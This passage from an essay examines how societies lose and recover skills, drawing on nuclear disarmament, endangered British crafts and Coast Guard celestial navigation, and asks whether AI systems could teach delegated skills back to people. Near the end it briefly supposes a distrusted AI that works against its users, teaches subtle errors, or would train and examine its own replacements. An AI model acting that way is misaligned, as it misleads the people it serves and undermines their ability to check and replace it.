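These countries were also learning for the first time. A country that had given up its weapons would have its own archives and, for some decades, retired designers who could relearn the work or teach it. It would be closer to the position of Overthrow, who could telephone Turnock, than to that of the Soviet scientists. The argument becomes stronger once those people have died, but there has not yet been a case that tests this.

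The designers' testimony has a weakness, since people seldom tell an interviewer that a computer could replace them. The designers were also talking about the software of the early 1990s.

According to the writer Jonathan Schell, humanity can never rid itself of what it knows about building nuclear weapons. Ford, in a paper quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, conceded that this might be true but replied that relearning such an arcane skill after a long absence can be "terribly hard". Both can be right, because Schell denied that the knowledge could ever be lost completely, while Ford was concerned with how long a state would take to recover the skill. That recovery time is what matters for practical irreversibility.

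The standard of work also matters. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that their research did not rule out someone building a crude weapon fairly quickly. Their claim is most convincing for sophisticated modern designs, just as the Navy's loss was most serious for navigation done entirely by hand.

A more recent article, *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), treats tacit knowledge as only one part of what a disarming state would have to dismantle. It describes a weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the state dismantles all of these. Gold beating in Britain fits this view. The country still has somebody who can do it, but he has no buyers, apprentices or working factory, and his skill alone is not enough to sustain a trade.

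The evidence suggests that people who have only written records of a skill should expect recovering it to be slow and expensive. It doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, or how many years having only records would add.

### Two kinds of unwritten knowledge

What Turnock told Overthrow about grades of wire was unwritten, or at least hard to find, but it wasn't tacit, since he could have written it down in a few lines. Knowing by feel when a strip of ash is ready to bend is tacit, and Overthrow had to learn it by breaking a lot of wood.

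An organisation can easily save the first kind of knowledge by interviewing people before they leave, but the second kind survives only if someone keeps practising. To find out how much of each a task involves, a manager could give the manual to a capable outsider, ask them to do the job, and note every question they ask. Some of the answers can be added to the manual. The mistakes the outsider still makes after getting all the answers show roughly how much they have left to learn by doing.

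### False alarms and hidden losses

The Red List found no working sieve makers in 2017, but the craft could be revived because a retired sieve maker was still alive. When a practitioner count is zero, a planner should therefore look for retired practitioners, foreign ones, people in related trades, hobbyists, tools and records before calling the skill lost. Bertram expected the first Red List to prompt corrections of this kind and wanted people to send them in. Publishing a count of zero can also help, since both new sieve makers took up the craft because of the listing.

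The opposite mistake, thinking a skill is safe when it isn't, is probably more dangerous, because nobody searches for a skill they think they still have. In 2019, Smith, the sign painter who disputes the listing of gold beating, was the only person who could teach all the techniques of reverse glass sign painting, the craft behind the gilded windows and mirrors of Victorian pubs. The craft looked healthy because more than 300 people in the UK had taken lessons from him, but none had mastered enough of the techniques to take his place. By 2025 Heritage Crafts was describing the craft as "resurgent". Tinsmithing was rated viable in 2017 and critically endangered in 2019. The first rating was falsely reassuring, either because it was wrong or because the craft then declined remarkably fast.

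A skill can also be lost while the rules still require it and the equipment is still there. The Coast Guard required its largest ships to stay proficient in celestial navigation, and the ships had sextants. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation*, most of the sextants got more attention during the annual inventory than from the officers meant to use them. An audit of rules and equipment could still have found nothing wrong. Similarly, any survey in 2010 would have counted the successor Turnock found that year as a trainee, but seven years later the craft had no maker.

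### Could an AI system teach a skill back?

If people have delegated a task to an AI system and forgotten how to do it, the system may seem the obvious teacher, because it doesn't retire and can teach thousands of people at once. In the earlier example, 50 teachers needed 13 years to produce 6,000 practitioners. A system that could teach everyone at the same time would cut this to one two-year course. If it could do only half the teaching, so that each human teacher could handle eight trainees instead of four, recovery would still take 11 years.

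Of these cases, the training on the Essex comes closest to a machine teaching a skill back to people. GPS helped the crew learn by giving them the right answer to compare with their own. But GPS finds a position by timing radio signals from satellites, so Chlaupek and her chief quartermaster had to show the crew how to hold a sextant and where a calculation had gone wrong. An AI system can likewise be excellent at a task while using a method that no person could follow.

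Language models can do more, because they can explain a human method step by step, set exercises and answer questions. They are likely to be most useful for skills that people have written down thoroughly, such as calculating tax, which are also the easiest to recover from books. Overthrow could not have learnt about Turnock's tightening tool from any such system unless somebody had first recorded how to make it. An AI system that watched learners through a camera might help with physical skills by pointing out mistakes, if it had been trained on recordings of good practitioners, which have to be made while those practitioners are still working.

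The trials of learning with AI are only partly relevant. In the Turkish school, the chatbot instructed to protect learning largely avoided the harm that the ordinary one caused. But those students also had human teachers, and the trial did not test whether software could replace the last person who knew a subject.

Relying on the AI as a teacher also assumes that it will be available. If people need to take the task back because the system has broken down or a government has switched it off, the lessons stop too. They would have to train beforehand or keep a separate teaching copy that would still work.

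The plan is weakest when people want the task back because they no longer trust the AI. A system that makes a subtle error in its work may teach the same error. Suppose an enemy had been feeding the Essex false GPS signals while the crew practised. The sailors would have compared good star sights with a wrong position and learnt to doubt themselves. They could have discovered the problem only by checking their position against something independent of GPS, such as a lighthouse marked on the chart. People learning from an AI they distrust also need an independent check, such as the text of the law, a set of old cases with known outcomes, or an expert who still has the skill. They also need someone other than the AI to mark the final test. If they fear that the system is working against them, it would be reckless to let it train and examine its own replacements.

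Even a reliable system can teach people a skill only if whoever controls it allows it to. Human experts sometimes refuse to teach. An account on the craftsman Robin Wood's website says that men from small industrial trades, trained on strict guild or union terms, often would not pass on their skills. A company that sells an AI service has a clearer motive to refuse, since a customer who learns to do the work may stop paying. An organisation that expects to need such lessons could include a right to them in its contract.

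It makes sense to start practising while the system still works and people still trust it, as the Essex's crew did. They first practised with GPS available to check their answers, then covered the screens on the bridge. Elsewhere on the ship, a separate team tracked its position on GPS, with orders to step in if the ship strayed ten miles from its track. A claims office could do something similar by having staff decide a batch of cases alone while the AI processes the same cases out of their sight. A supervisor would intervene only when the two results differed by more than a set amount. Each exercise would show how many people could do the work unaided, and those who did it well could teach the next group.
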